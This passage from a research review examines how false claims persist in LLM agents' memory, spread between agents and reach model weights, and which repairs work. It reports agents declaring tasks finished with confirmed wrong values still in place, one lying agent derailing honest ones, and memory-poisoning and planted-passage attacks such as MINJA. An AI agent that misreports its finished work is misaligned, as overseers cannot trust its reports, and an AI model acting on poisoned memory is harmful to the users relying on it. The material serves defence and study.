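With 10 initial records, 9 of them false, and 150 false additions, the ceiling on the false share is $159/160$, or 0.994. Adding 40 verified records lowers it to $159/200$, or 0.795. To guarantee that fewer than half of the records are false, someone would have to add 159 verified records instead of 40.

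The ceiling is a worst case, because verified records also make the agent write fewer false ones. But the store did reach it in 28 of Gemma's 44 runs without verified records, ending with 159 false records out of 160. The one true record remains, so an agent that samples such a store repeatedly can occasionally find the right answer.

In this model, the damage isn't strictly permanent, because enough verified records will always outnumber the false ones. But repair takes more verified records with every false record the agent adds in the meantime.

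### Early verification

Verified records help most if they arrive early. Chen and colleagues added a fixed number of them to runs of 150 steps, all at the start, evenly throughout, or all at the end. The table gives the share of runs that ended mostly false, which was 47% without verification. Each figure comes from 15 runs.

| Verified records added | At the start | Evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
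| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Adding one true record to a store of $n$ records lowers the false share to $n/(n+1)$ of its previous value. Adding fifteen to a store of 10 therefore cuts the false share to 40% of what it was, while adding fifteen to a store of 145 cuts it only to 91%. The timing wouldn't affect the final composition if the model wrote the same records either way, but after an early correction it retrieves fewer falsehoods and so writes fewer of its own.

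These percentages are rough. In the larger experiment, 79% of runs without verification ended mostly false, compared with 47% here, so the 15 runs happened to use easy cases. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 220 runs for each schedule and more verified records. Early verification again did best and late verification worst, but the differences were smaller. With 45 verified records, the final false share averaged 59% of its ceiling when the records came early, 67% when they were evenly spaced, and 77% when they came late.

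The late records also had little time to influence later answers, because the researchers measured the store as soon as the last one had arrived, while an early record could influence more than a hundred. The experiment therefore shows that each verification helps more when done early, but it doesn't show that clean evidence stops having an effect once the store is mostly false. Testing that would require letting the agent keep writing to the store after the late records arrive.

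### A safeguard that protects the error

Chen and colleagues tested a simple safeguard in which the program saved a new answer only if it matched the majority of the records retrieved from the store.

This check helped or made no difference in all five models when one of the ten initial records was false, but it made things worse in all five when nine were false. Any eight records from a store with nine false ones include at least seven false ones, so the check rejects every correct answer and the store can never gain a second true record. In a follow-up with three models, the final false share averaged 73%, 75% and 93% without the check, and 99.4% for each model with it. The check discarded correct answers that some of these models had been giving despite the false records they read.

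An accounts agent with this safeguard might read in the contract that the term is 30 days but refuse to save that figure because most of its notes give 60. Screened revision, which lets an agent reject any input that contradicts its core beliefs, has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues point out that other memory systems use richer checks, such as also considering how recent or useful a record is, so their result may not apply to those systems.

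Labelling each record with its source didn't reliably help either. It made mostly false outcomes less common in only two of the five models. In one case the copy rate fell from 80% to 22%, but in another it rose from 31% to 58%. A label such as "written by the agent" is useful only if such records are right more or less often than the others. In this loop they may be right just as often, because the agent copies both true and false records.

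### How much depends on the memory system?

Real memory systems usually rank records by their similarity to the question rather than choosing them at random. Chen and colleagues tested a retriever that does this. When one of the ten starting records was false, 3% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 53% under random retrieval. When nine were false, 100% did, compared with 93% under random retrieval.

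Ranking had this effect because it kept returning the same eight records. The agent stored its new answers but hardly ever retrieved them, so the store moved towards whichever side had the majority in those eight. Neither a false record nor a correction can affect later answers if it never ranks highly. This also limits how far the earlier percentages apply to agents in use, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to know how often real memory stores behave like their simulation.

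A store that replaces old entries differs more fundamentally, because an error can leave it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, describe a memory system with four slots for each task, whose contents the agent updates or replaces. Suppose that at each update a sound entry goes bad with probability $a$ and a bad one becomes sound with probability $b$. In the long run, the share of bad entries is

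$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

and a bad entry lasts for $1/b$ updates on average. If $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.2, a fifth of the entries are bad at any time and each lasts for about five updates. Unlike in the growing store, the starting point eventually makes no difference. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers quickly. If it never gets evidence against a false note, $b$ is close to zero and the note can stay for a very long time.

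*Darwinian Memory* (2026) models another design of this kind, a store that checks entries when the agent reuses them and deletes those that fail. This store also settles at a steady ratio of bad entries to good ones. A bad entry disappears only if the agent uses it and the check catches the error.

Replacement can also go wrong if the system keeps the wrong entries. Many systems score each note by how well the agent did on the tasks for which it retrieved that note, and then favour notes with high scores. Suppose the accounts agent retrieves a useless note together with a correct one and pays the invoice on time. Both notes get credit, and the useless one becomes more likely to come back. Yang and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap. They show that the expected squared error in a note's score, compared with the success rate that the note itself would produce, is

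$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved the note and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rewards. More experience shrinks the second term but leaves the bias, which comes from whatever else the agent retrieved and which tasks it was doing. A system can therefore become more and more certain of a misleading score. The "errors" in this analysis are notes that look more useful than they are, and such notes needn't be false.

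### Errors passed between agents

An agent can also get its own error back through other agents. If the accounts agent tells a forecasting agent that the term is 60 days and later reads a forecast based on that figure, it may take the forecast as independent support for the figure.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, simulated six agents with private memories and a shared collection of web pages. One agent, the fabricator, promoted a false claim about something fictitious. The other five had no instruction to favour it. Over ten rounds, the agents searched the pages, exchanged messages and updated their memories, and any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it. The study used 540 such claims.

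When asked alone, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds in a group, the ordinary agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. On average, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 35.1%, GPT-5.5 50.4% and Qwen3-32B 94.5%. Larger models weren't consistently harder to mislead.

Agents also kept accepting the false claims after the fabricator stopped making them. In tests with two smaller models, the researchers silenced the fabricator after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance of the claims had changed by less than one percentage point.

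The agents' own articles seem to have played only a small part in sustaining this error. Acceptance stayed high even when the researchers stopped the ordinary agents from publishing, so the fabricator's articles, together with messages and private memories, were enough to sustain it. The collection also contained no prior information about the invented things, so after the fabricator left, nothing contradicted the claim and all the specific evidence still supported the agents' belief.

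Corrections worked fairly well when they arrived. Without any defence, acceptance of the claim in this part of the study was 84.4%. Articles refuting the claim, added from round six, reduced it to 57.1%, and a correction sent directly to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. The direct correction probably worked better because every agent received it, whereas an agent might not find a refuting article. A general reminder to think independently, given from the start, reduced acceptance only to 79.7%. Yu and colleagues stopped at round ten, so it isn't clear whether further corrections would have lowered the remaining 27.8%.

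Groups of agents can also be misled even when they hold good evidence of their own. In Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), *When Truth Is Distributed*, five agents each saw part of a story in which people moved an object several times. Together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. When all five were honest, most of the group found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one lied about what it had seen, this fell to 14.2%, not counting the liar's own vote. About half of the failures ended in agreement on the false location and half in no agreement.

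The honest agents kept repeating the false testimony after the liar left the discussion. Adding observers who had seen nothing made false agreement less common, but it didn't help the group find the truth. Some of the drop may have come from losing the liar's true account, since that agent had witnessed the object's last move. The three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, also ran with little or no reasoning, which may have made them easier to mislead.

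### Errors that return in cautious language

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, measured more directly what recycling adds. Models wrote short articles from a mixture of true and false accounts of an event. After two rounds, the process split into two branches. Models in one branch received the previous round's articles as part of their material, while models in the other received the same amount of outside material instead. Both branches also kept receiving new outside accounts, most of them false.

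Recycling made the false claim slightly more common, but fewer articles endorsed it. After five rounds, 92 of 96 articles in the recycling branch contained the complete claim and 14 endorsed it, compared with 85 and 22 of 96 in the other branch. Articles began to report, for example, that "most community posts" placed an event in Houston, without saying whether this was right.

The seven extra articles are a small effect, and the outside material already produced the error in most cases. To test whether the error depended on recycled text, Liu removed the false detail from earlier articles and asked models to write the next one. Across the twelve main test facts, this made almost no difference, because the models could still get the detail from the outside accounts. In one set, 36 of 48 articles in each condition contained the claim without rejecting it. Removing an error from an agent's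 old output may therefore achieve little while the agent can still read it in the original source.

However, the change in wording matters for memory. A note such as "some records give 60 days" is true and sounds careful, but the next agent still gets the wrong figure from it. If that agent drops the words "some records give", the false belief returns.

### Errors that reach the weights

A falsehood can also reach a model's weights if a developer later trains on records of an agent's work or on web pages that agents have written. Researchers have tested the training step by deliberately training a model on false text and seeing what it learns, but no experiment here follows a deployed agent's mistake through to the next model.

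Reading a fact in a prompt affects a model differently from training on that fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model treat any fact in its prompt as if it had learned it in training. This required special training, and even then the effect was weaker on some tests than training on the fact directly.

Such studies often use a very large amount of false text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports using 40,000 artificial documents of about 500 tokens each, or around 20 million tokens in total, to implant one false fact. One mistaken note from an accounts agent is tiny by comparison, but a claim that thousands of agents repeat in public might add up to a substantial amount of text.

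In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on a smaller number of false statements, 1,000 per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained matched controls on the true statements. The models trained on false statements rated the false capital as more likely than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

The models' decisions changed much less. In a guessing game, each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. The rule chose the false capital in 2.7% to 21.3% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for the controls. So a model can give a false answer when asked directly and still mostly act on the true one.

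*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) examined models trained to assert false facts. All of them gave the false answer, but they differed in how strongly they still represented the true fact internally. Those that represented it most strongly also tended to be the most misaligned, meaning that they behaved in ways their developers wouldn't want. Getting a model to assert a falsehood may therefore have side effects that asking about that fact wouldn't reveal.

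Tian and Rizoiu also tested two ways of undoing the damage. One was further training on text that didn't mention the affected countries. It failed, and in one study the number of prompts on which the model gave the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. This fits the earlier result that errors about fixed facts don't fade by themselves.

Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. In one experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training text. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons but won only 10.8% of the guessing games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. A control model that was never corrupted won 88.4% after the same correction.

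This is a large residual effect, but it doesn't look like a hidden belief in the false capitals. The rule chose a false capital in only 25 of 825 games. The model's yes-or-no answers had become close to random, even on questions where the true and false capitals called for the same answer. It seems to have lost some of its ability to use what it knew. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected model won 82.7% of games, scoring above the controls in some comparisons and below them in others. These results come from one small model and three runs per condition, so they show that such damage is possible but not how common it is.

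A model can also repeat a false story without the details that came with it. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales reported taking legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on such posts and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model claimed that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of those 15 gave the number 183.

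As training continued, the model gave the exact number, 183, in only 3 of 48 replies, down from 22. A developer who searched its answers for that number would have concluded that the error was disappearing, but the model's estimates stayed too high. The researchers used each reply to decide whether more than 50 people had been charged and whether more than 100 had, and the number of wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Part of this rise was unrelated to the posts, since models trained on neutral text also drifted upwards and ended with 68 wrong decisions out of 96.

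## What repairs a damaged belief state?

Developers can repair an agent that has adopted a false claim by editing its history, withdrawing the conclusions it drew from a bad source, or restoring an older version of a note. They can also lower its confidence, bring back the original evidence, or make a false note harder to retrieve. These repairs start after the agent has adopted an error, whereas sceptical prompts and repeated queries mostly try to prevent it from doing so.

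The best-supported repairs keep a record of the error. An agent does better if its history describes the mistake, and it can correct the effects of a false claim if it has a record of which conclusions depended on it. Rewriting the history as if the mistake never happened can leave the agent worse off than making no repair.

### Rewriting the history

An agent that acted on a false claim has usually changed something outside its context. Removing old mistakes from the context seems sensible because they can cause new ones, but it doesn't undo those outside changes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested edits that change the history but not the outside world.

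In the study's first experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. It queries tools to find the right value for each square and then commits that value. The researchers saved the exact state of the task at 319 moments when an agent had committed a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then each took over from those states with one of four histories. The researchers measured recovery, the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that ended up right.

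| History that the new model received | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Original plus an empty note of the same length as the truthful one | 50.6% |
| Original plus a truthful note naming the error and the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten so that the agent seems to have committed the right value | 43.7% |

The grid contained the wrong value in all four conditions. The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points compared with the empty note. The rewritten history lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with the original history, although it showed the model the right value and the original didn't. A model that only copied values from its context would have done better with the rewritten history.

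One likely reason for the loss is that a model doesn't return to a square that its history presents as finished. That would explain at most the 2.3 of the 6.4 points that came from the square with the error. The other 4.1 came from squares that the edit didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for those.

The truthful note helped mainly by correcting the error it named, which accounted for 11.6 of the 15.2 points gained. In the 47 cases where the wrong square wasn't among those scored, the note raised GPT-5.5's score by 7.8 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 10.6.

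The note also gave the model the answer, which a developer may not have. In a follow-up, a note that identified the wrong action and value but offered no replacement had no clear effect. A note with only the right value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. The comparison between the truthful note and the rewritten history is also imperfect, because the note arrived as a user message and the rewritten value as the agent's own action, and models may give more weight to user messages.

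Mismatches like this also arise without editing. The saved states came from a pool of 1,350 ordinary runs. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of these, and in 393 of those the grid still held a wrong value that the tool had confirmed saving.

### Correcting a belief does not undo an action

The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The researchers stopped an agent just after its first successful change to a database. They either kept the change or restored the database to its earlier state. Separately, they either kept the receipt, the tool's message confirming the change, or replaced it with an error message. The same two models then tried to finish the task, in a total of 1,040 runs.

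| Database | Task success after a failure receipt | Task success after a success receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The change is absent | 45% | 28% |
| The change is present | 38% | 49% |

The models did better in both rows when the receipt was true. A false success receipt can lead an agent to skip a step it still has to do. A false failure receipt can make it repeat a step, such as paying a supplier. In 40 of the 65 task types, the change had added a row to the database. Claude Sonnet 5 added that row again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

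After a success receipt, the models repeated the request in 53% of runs if the change was missing and in 10% if it was present, so they often discovered the true state of the database instead of relying on the receipt alone. When Pakhomov and colleagues extended the test to eight models, the effect of a success receipt clearly depended on the actual state of the database in six of them. However, only the failure receipt stated explicitly whether any data had changed, so some of the effect may come from the wording.

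In the payment case, suppose a developer replaces "60 days" with "30 days" throughout the context and changes the agent's record of the payment order to match. The history now shows a payment scheduled for 31 March, but the payment system still has an order for 30 April. The agent has no reason to check the order, so the supplier gets its money a month late. It would be safer to leave the mistake in the history, add a note that the term is 30 days and that the order still has the wrong date, and have the agent cancel the order.

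Some repair systems avoid the mismatch by rewinding the context and the environment together. This works for files and databases with saved copies, but not for money that has left the account or an email that someone has read.

Deleting the failed step from the context may not help either, because an agent that can't see its failed attempt has no reason to try something else. Pakhomov and colleagues describe an experiment by Gumaan on small models in which agents that retried from a clean context repeated the failed call most often and were no more likely to complete the task.

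### Withdrawing a source and its consequences

A truthful note corrects one claim, but the agent needs provenance to find the conclusions it drew from that claim. Jon Doyle described a program for this in 1979, called a truth maintenance system. It works in four steps:

1. Store every conclusion with its reasons. A reason is a set of beliefs that together justify the conclusion, and a conclusion can have several reasons.
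2. When a source turns out to be unreliable, withdraw the claims that came only from it.
3. Withdraw every conclusion with a reason that used one of those claims, then every conclusion that used those conclusions, and so on.
4. Restore any withdrawn conclusion that still has a complete reason among the remaining beliefs, and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose the payment agent has read the faulty summary, an invoice dated 1 March, and a notice from the finance department that freezes all payments to this supplier until April. It has concluded from these documents that payment is due on 30 April and that the March cash forecast needs no entry. The finance department then withdraws the summary.

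| Belief | Stored reasons | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The term is 60 days | The summary | Withdrawn |
| Payment is due on 30 April | The 60-day term and the invoice date | Withdrawn |
| The March forecast needs no entry | (a) The due date of 30 April, or (b) the freeze on payments | Kept because of (b) |

The agent now has no view on the due date, which is right because it hasn't read the contract yet. When it does, it can add the 30-day term and derive the new due date of 31 March. The agent keeps its conclusion about the forecast because the freeze still supports it. If the finance department later lifts the freeze, that conclusion will have no remaining support, and the program will withdraw it too.

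The program withdraws everything before restoring anything, so that false beliefs can't support each other. In the earlier example of two notes that seemed to confirm the 60-day term, the program would restore neither, because neither has a reason that leads back to a source still in use.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from 1986, stores the sets of original assumptions that support each belief instead of its immediate reasons. The due date has one set, {summary, invoice}, and the forecast has two, {summary, invoice} and {freeze notice}. To withdraw the summary, the program crosses out every set that contains it, which leaves the due date with no support and the forecast with one set. The agent can also compare what follows from the summary with what follows from the contract before deciding which to trust. But the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

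Almeida and Casals argue that because designers in this period had to make their programs run on real machines, the programs may contain practical insights that later research overlooked. Park and colleagues found that language models often dropped conclusions that still had support. A truth maintenance system can't make this error, but it can only use reasons that somebody has recorded. *MemShift* (2026) points out that software build systems benefit from discarding outdated results because rebuilding them is deterministic. Recomputing is less reliable for a language-model agent, which may, for example, get a due date wrong when it recalculates it.

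### Tests of dependency tracking

The strongest test of these ideas on language-model agents is in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A simulated agent publishes items such as software libraries, which must first pass a check. A library passes only if everything it relies on also passes. In one example, the agent checks a library and saves a note that it passed. Much later, the user mentions that a security key has been revoked. The library relies on a model signed with that key, but the user mentions only the key. When the user asks to publish the library, the agent finds its old note.

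Agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this way. The researchers' system, Tether, stores each result with the exact versions it relied on. Before showing the agent a passing result, Tether searches the whole memory store for a failure in anything the result depends on. If it finds one, it presents the result as unsettled, and the agent can rerun the check. With Tether, agents published 0.3% of the unsafe items and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

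Two comparisons suggest that the stored dependencies were responsible. Discarding every stored result after any failure was equally safe but required 32% more checks. Agents with the ordinary memory still published 25% of the unsafe items when given access to the entire store, so access to all the facts wasn't enough.

Tether depends on recording dependencies at the right time. The note-writing model recorded 99.8% of them when the user stated them in the same session as the check. But when the user stated them in separate sessions, agents published 9.4% to 22.1% of the unsafe items. A payment agent could have the same problem if it saved the term in one session and the due date in another.

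The notes in this test were true when the agent wrote them, so the test covers support that fails later rather than evidence that was false from the start. The repair is the same in both cases. But every item needed all of its dependencies to pass, so the test never required an agent to keep a conclusion because a second reason still supported it, as in the forecast example.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a truth maintenance system for notes in natural language. It keeps a replaced fact, because the fact may still answer a question about the past. It marks conclusions drawn from that fact as needing verification, and it labels past decisions based on those conclusions as historical records. They tested the system on 300 questions about changed facts. When they turned off the step that passes changes on to dependent notes, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, but the increase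 wasn't statistically significant. They supplied all the dependencies by hand.

Finding the dependencies automatically is the harder problem. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) presents a system that tries to recover them from the agent's interaction history and then applies Doyle's procedure. A missed dependency would leave a false conclusion in place, and an invented one would remove a conclusion the agent should have kept.

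### Restoring an earlier version

If a memory system overwrites a correct payment term with a false one, an agent that later learns of the mistake cannot restore the original from memory. Some systems therefore keep every version. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes one called Kumiho, which stores each note as a series of versions that cannot be edited and marks the current one with a movable tag. The system revises a belief by adding a version and moving the tag to it, and undoes the revision by moving the tag back. It withdraws a belief by removing the tag or hiding the note from the agent's searches.

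Park relates these operations to the AGM theory of belief revision. He offers proofs that Kumiho satisfies five basic AGM postulates and two postulates for belief bases, and he deliberately rejects the recovery postulate. One of the belief-base postulates, Relevance, requires that withdrawing a claim removes only beliefs that help to imply it. Formally, if withdrawing $\alpha$ also removes $\beta$, there must be a set of the agent's beliefs that doesn't imply $\alpha$ on its own but does when $\beta$ is added.

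The proof fails for notes that contain more than one belief. Suppose a note records that the payment term is 60 days and that the contract covers exports. Withdrawing the payment term removes the tag from the whole note, so the agent also loses the belief about exports, which does nothing to imply the payment term. The postulate requires that adding a removed belief back restore the withdrawn claim, but adding back a belief like this one doesn't, as is conceded in the proof. Storing one belief per note, which Kumiho allows, would avoid the problem.

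Kumiho also records which notes depend on which, and its AnalyzeImpact function lists everything downstream of a given note. But the formal withdrawal operation acts only on notes that contain the withdrawn claim. The note with the due date would stay active until the agent ran the function and reviewed the results.

Kumiho passed all 49 of its automated tests of the postulates, so the program follows its definitions in those cases. On LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether a system applies information from earlier in a long conversation, it scored 93.3%, or around 85% when the benchmark's creators tested it. Neither result shows how well an agent recovers after storing something false.

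*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) tested P-Mem, a system that records which value each new value replaced. In a simulated household, a false update changed an object's recorded location. A later message stated that the new location was wrong but didn't repeat the old one. P-Mem restored the right location in every case where it had stored the false update, while a version that deleted old values never restored it.

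Keeping the old value seems to matter more than storing it in an elaborate structure. A model that searched the original messages found the right location in 97.9% of cases when the retraction came immediately, and in 92.0% when 32 unrelated events came first. But the system must also be able to make the old value current again. Graphiti, another memory system, kept the old location but recovered in none of the cases, because it has no operation for reopening a replaced entry.

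P-Mem had a larger advantage when a fact changed many times. After eight genuine changes, it always gave the current location, while a model that searched the original messages did so 25% of the time. In natural conversations, however, P-Mem often missed changes that a user mentioned in passing. It gave outdated answers to 33.3% of questions about changed facts when it used only its stored current values, compared with 23.6% when it searched the conversation. P-Mem also links each value to its evidence and to the value it replaced, but not to the conclusions an agent drew from it, so rolling back the payment term would not correct the due date calculated from that term.

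### Storing probabilities

Another approach is to store several possible explanations rather than commit to one. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service repeatedly time out. If the agent records that the service has failed, it may never try again and so never learn that the service was only busy. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations with a probability for each and shows both to the agent.

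When a new observation supports an explanation with strength $\Delta$, its probability changes from $p$ to

$$p' = \min\big[\,1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\,\big]$$

The limit of 0.99 prevents the agent from treating a claim as certain. If one document gives "60 days" a probability of 0.6 and two more each support it with strength 0.6, the probability rises to 0.84 and then to about 0.94. The formula treats the documents as independent, so three copies of one faulty summary would raise the probability just as much.

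BeliefMem corrects such an error quickly. If the contract then supports 30 days, the system cuts the probability of 60 days to 0.25, no matter how many documents supported it before. A Bayesian reasoner who had mistaken the copies for independent reports would need several corrections. But a single false document would cut the probability of a true, well-supported term just as sharply.

Liao and colleagues found that BeliefMem had the best average score of the systems they compared on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. These are ordinary memory and task tests, so the scores don't measure recovery from a false claim. The researchers also report adversarial experiments in support of the design.

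Singh tested more directly when stored probabilities help. Singh's system, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it by Bayes' rule. On 385 LoCoMo questions, Singh compared Nous with a version that kept only the latest value. Nous scored 36.8 for word overlap with the correct answers, and the simpler version scored 36.3. When another model judged the answers, Nous scored 69.6 and the simpler version scored 72.5. The probabilities made almost no difference, apparently because people in these conversations rarely contradict themselves, so the questions barely test how well a system resolves conflicts.

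Nous did much better on a test made of contradictions once it also used each statement's wording to estimate how reliable the statement was. It gave less weight to phrases such as "I think" than to "confirmed". Across four kinds of scenario, it identified the current value every time, compared with 67% of the time for keeping the latest value and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. Singh wrote these scenarios so that confident statements were usually true. In a fifth kind, where the false statements were the confident ones, Nous was always wrong.

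Singh limited how much weight Nous could give a statement based on its source, however confident it sounded, because an attacker can easily write confidently. In a simulation, four trusted reports established a true value, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false reports through a channel with a reliability of 0.2. The false value never replaced the true one with these limits in place, but always did without them.

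The update rule suggests why this works so well. If only two values are possible, a report from a source with a reliability of 0.2 has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so every false report makes the false value less likely. The rule also fits Singh's finding that the defence holds up to a reliability of 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. At 0.55, fifty false reports multiply the odds of the false value by about 23,000, which outweighs the factor of 6,561 from four trusted reports with a reliability of 0.9.

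The same arithmetic can stop an agent from recovering. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a reliability of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. An accounts agent that distrusted supplier websites this much could read the correct payment term on one of them and become more confident in the wrong term.

Limits by source also fail if a trusted tool passes on the attacker's text. In the simulation, this attack succeeded every time unless the text kept its original source's low rating. Singh hasn't built a way to do this in a real agent. The flood test also began with the right belief in place, so it measures resistance to an error, whereas the contradiction test comes closer to measuring recovery.

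### Bringing back the evidence

An agent that has compacted its context often keeps a conclusion without the evidence behind it. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose context contains a short list of facts, hypotheses and tasks. The full tool results go into an archive, and each item on the list can link to the results that support it. If a later test fails, or the agent retracts a fact or reopens a finished task, the program running the agent puts the linked results back into the context.

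Suppose a coding agent reads a configuration file at step 6 and decides a setting is causing a crash. It changes the setting and marks the task as finished, and the file's contents leave the context. At step 24 the program crashes again. The agent gets the original file contents back, so it can reconsider its diagnosis instead of relying on its own summary.

The researchers tested this on 150 software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, with three runs per problem. Both versions of the agent had the same archive and could retrieve evidence for their current work. Letting the agent also retrieve evidence behind finished work raised its success rate from 80.0% to 86.9%, with almost no change in cost.

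The result shows that agents benefit from rereading the evidence behind conclusions they had considered settled. The tasks contained no planted errors, so it doesn't show how well the method handles a corrupted document. If the payment agent's note "60 days" linked to the faulty summary, the agent could see that the figure never came from the contract. Without that link, the program would have to search the archive for matching words. And if nothing seemed to go wrong, the agent might have no reason to recheck the figure.

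### Weakening suspicious memories

The repairs discussed so far need some sign that a claim is wrong. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, try to repair a memory store without one. Memory systems usually represent each note as a list of numbers and retrieve the notes whose numbers are most similar to those of the request. The researchers' system, DREAM, adds small random changes to these numbers and measures how well each note keeps its position relative to the rest of the store. Earlier work had found that planted notes tend to lose their position unusually easily, because attackers tune them to be retrieved for particular requests.

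DREAM gives every note a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies its retrieval score by this weight. In each round, the weight of a suspicious note shrinks, while that of a stable and useful note moves back towards 1:

$$w \to w\,e^{-\lambda} \quad\text{(suspicious)}, \qquad w \to w + a(1-w) \quad\text{(stable and useful)}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the speed of forgetting, and $a$ sets the speed of restoration. A suspicious note becomes harder to retrieve but stays in the store, so the system can restore it if the suspicion was wrong.

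In tests on poisoned memory, DREAM reduced the success rate of one type of attack by more than 95% on a medical-records task while still performing well on harmless requests. The repair needed no correct information about the planted claims. But these attacks relied on notes with an unnatural trigger, which makes them easier to recognise. DREAM also did well against a second type of attack with more natural wording, though the paper describes that result only as competitive with other defences.

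An accidental error would probably be much harder to detect this way. DREAM's stability score doesn't measure whether a note is true, and a note giving 60 days looks much like one giving 30. The system also forgets a note more slowly if the note has been useful, which may leave the system open to the memory-reward trap described earlier. DREAM looks for notes that differ from the average, and the researchers assume that only a small share of the store is malicious. If most of the store had become false, DREAM might single out the true notes instead.

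## When has the damage been overstated, and when has it been missed?

Some experiments make temporary harm look permanent because the agent never receives a correction, or because its memory contains little besides the false claim. An agent that never received a correction may need only the right document. Other experiments miss real harm because they score only the final answer. An agent that seems to have recovered may still have a false note that needs to be deleted.

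### Experiments without a correction

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, gave agents tools that returned fabricated material. In one experiment, agents judged whether claims were true after a search returned ten passages, and the researchers planted falsehoods in one, three or five of them. Five models from 2024 gave wrong verdicts on 7.9% of claims with no planted passages, 40.2% with one and 57.9% with five. The rates for planted passages exclude cases where the agent declined to give a verdict.

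This design measures how easily an agent adopts a false claim, which is the gap $\Delta(n)$ at $n = 0$. It also allows comparisons between models. With five planted passages, five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were wrong 42.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.4% for the older models.

But each run ended with the verdict, so no agent received a correction after adopting the error. In the paper's formal model, agents can't consult other sources at all. We therefore know how many agents the false passages misled, but not how many would have stayed misled after reading a refutation. The search results also included unaltered passages, but the agent read them together with the false ones, so they don't show how it would respond to a later correction.

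In another experiment, agents researched a topic in a collection that contained fake papers citing each other in a circle. Agents retrieved at least one fake paper in 59.1% of runs but went back to fake papers two or more times in only 0.9%, although the paper's abstract describes agents collapsing into "infinite loops". Runs that reached a fake paper used an average of 3.8 of their ten allowed retrieval calls and wasted about two of them on fake papers. Some agents later cited the fake papers as authoritative, but the 59.1% figure doesn't measure how often that happened.

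### Attacks on an empty memory

A poisoned note has more influence if the memory store contains nothing else. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. They used MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user's questions lead the agent to store false notes. Here the notes recorded one patient's data as having moved to another patient's number, so a later question about the first patient would return the second patient's records. MINJA's creators had reported success rates above 70% on most of their datasets.

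The table shows how often the attack succeeded as the researchers changed what was in memory and how many notes the agent retrieved.

| Legitimate notes already stored | Attack queries | Notes retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

If the store is empty before the attack, the agent can retrieve only the attacker's notes. When the store also held legitimate notes about the same patient, the three notes retrieved for GPT-4o-mini usually didn't include the false ones. Retrieving ten notes brought the false ones back into the context, but GPT-4o-mini still made fewer mistakes than with an initially empty store, presumably because it also saw correct examples.

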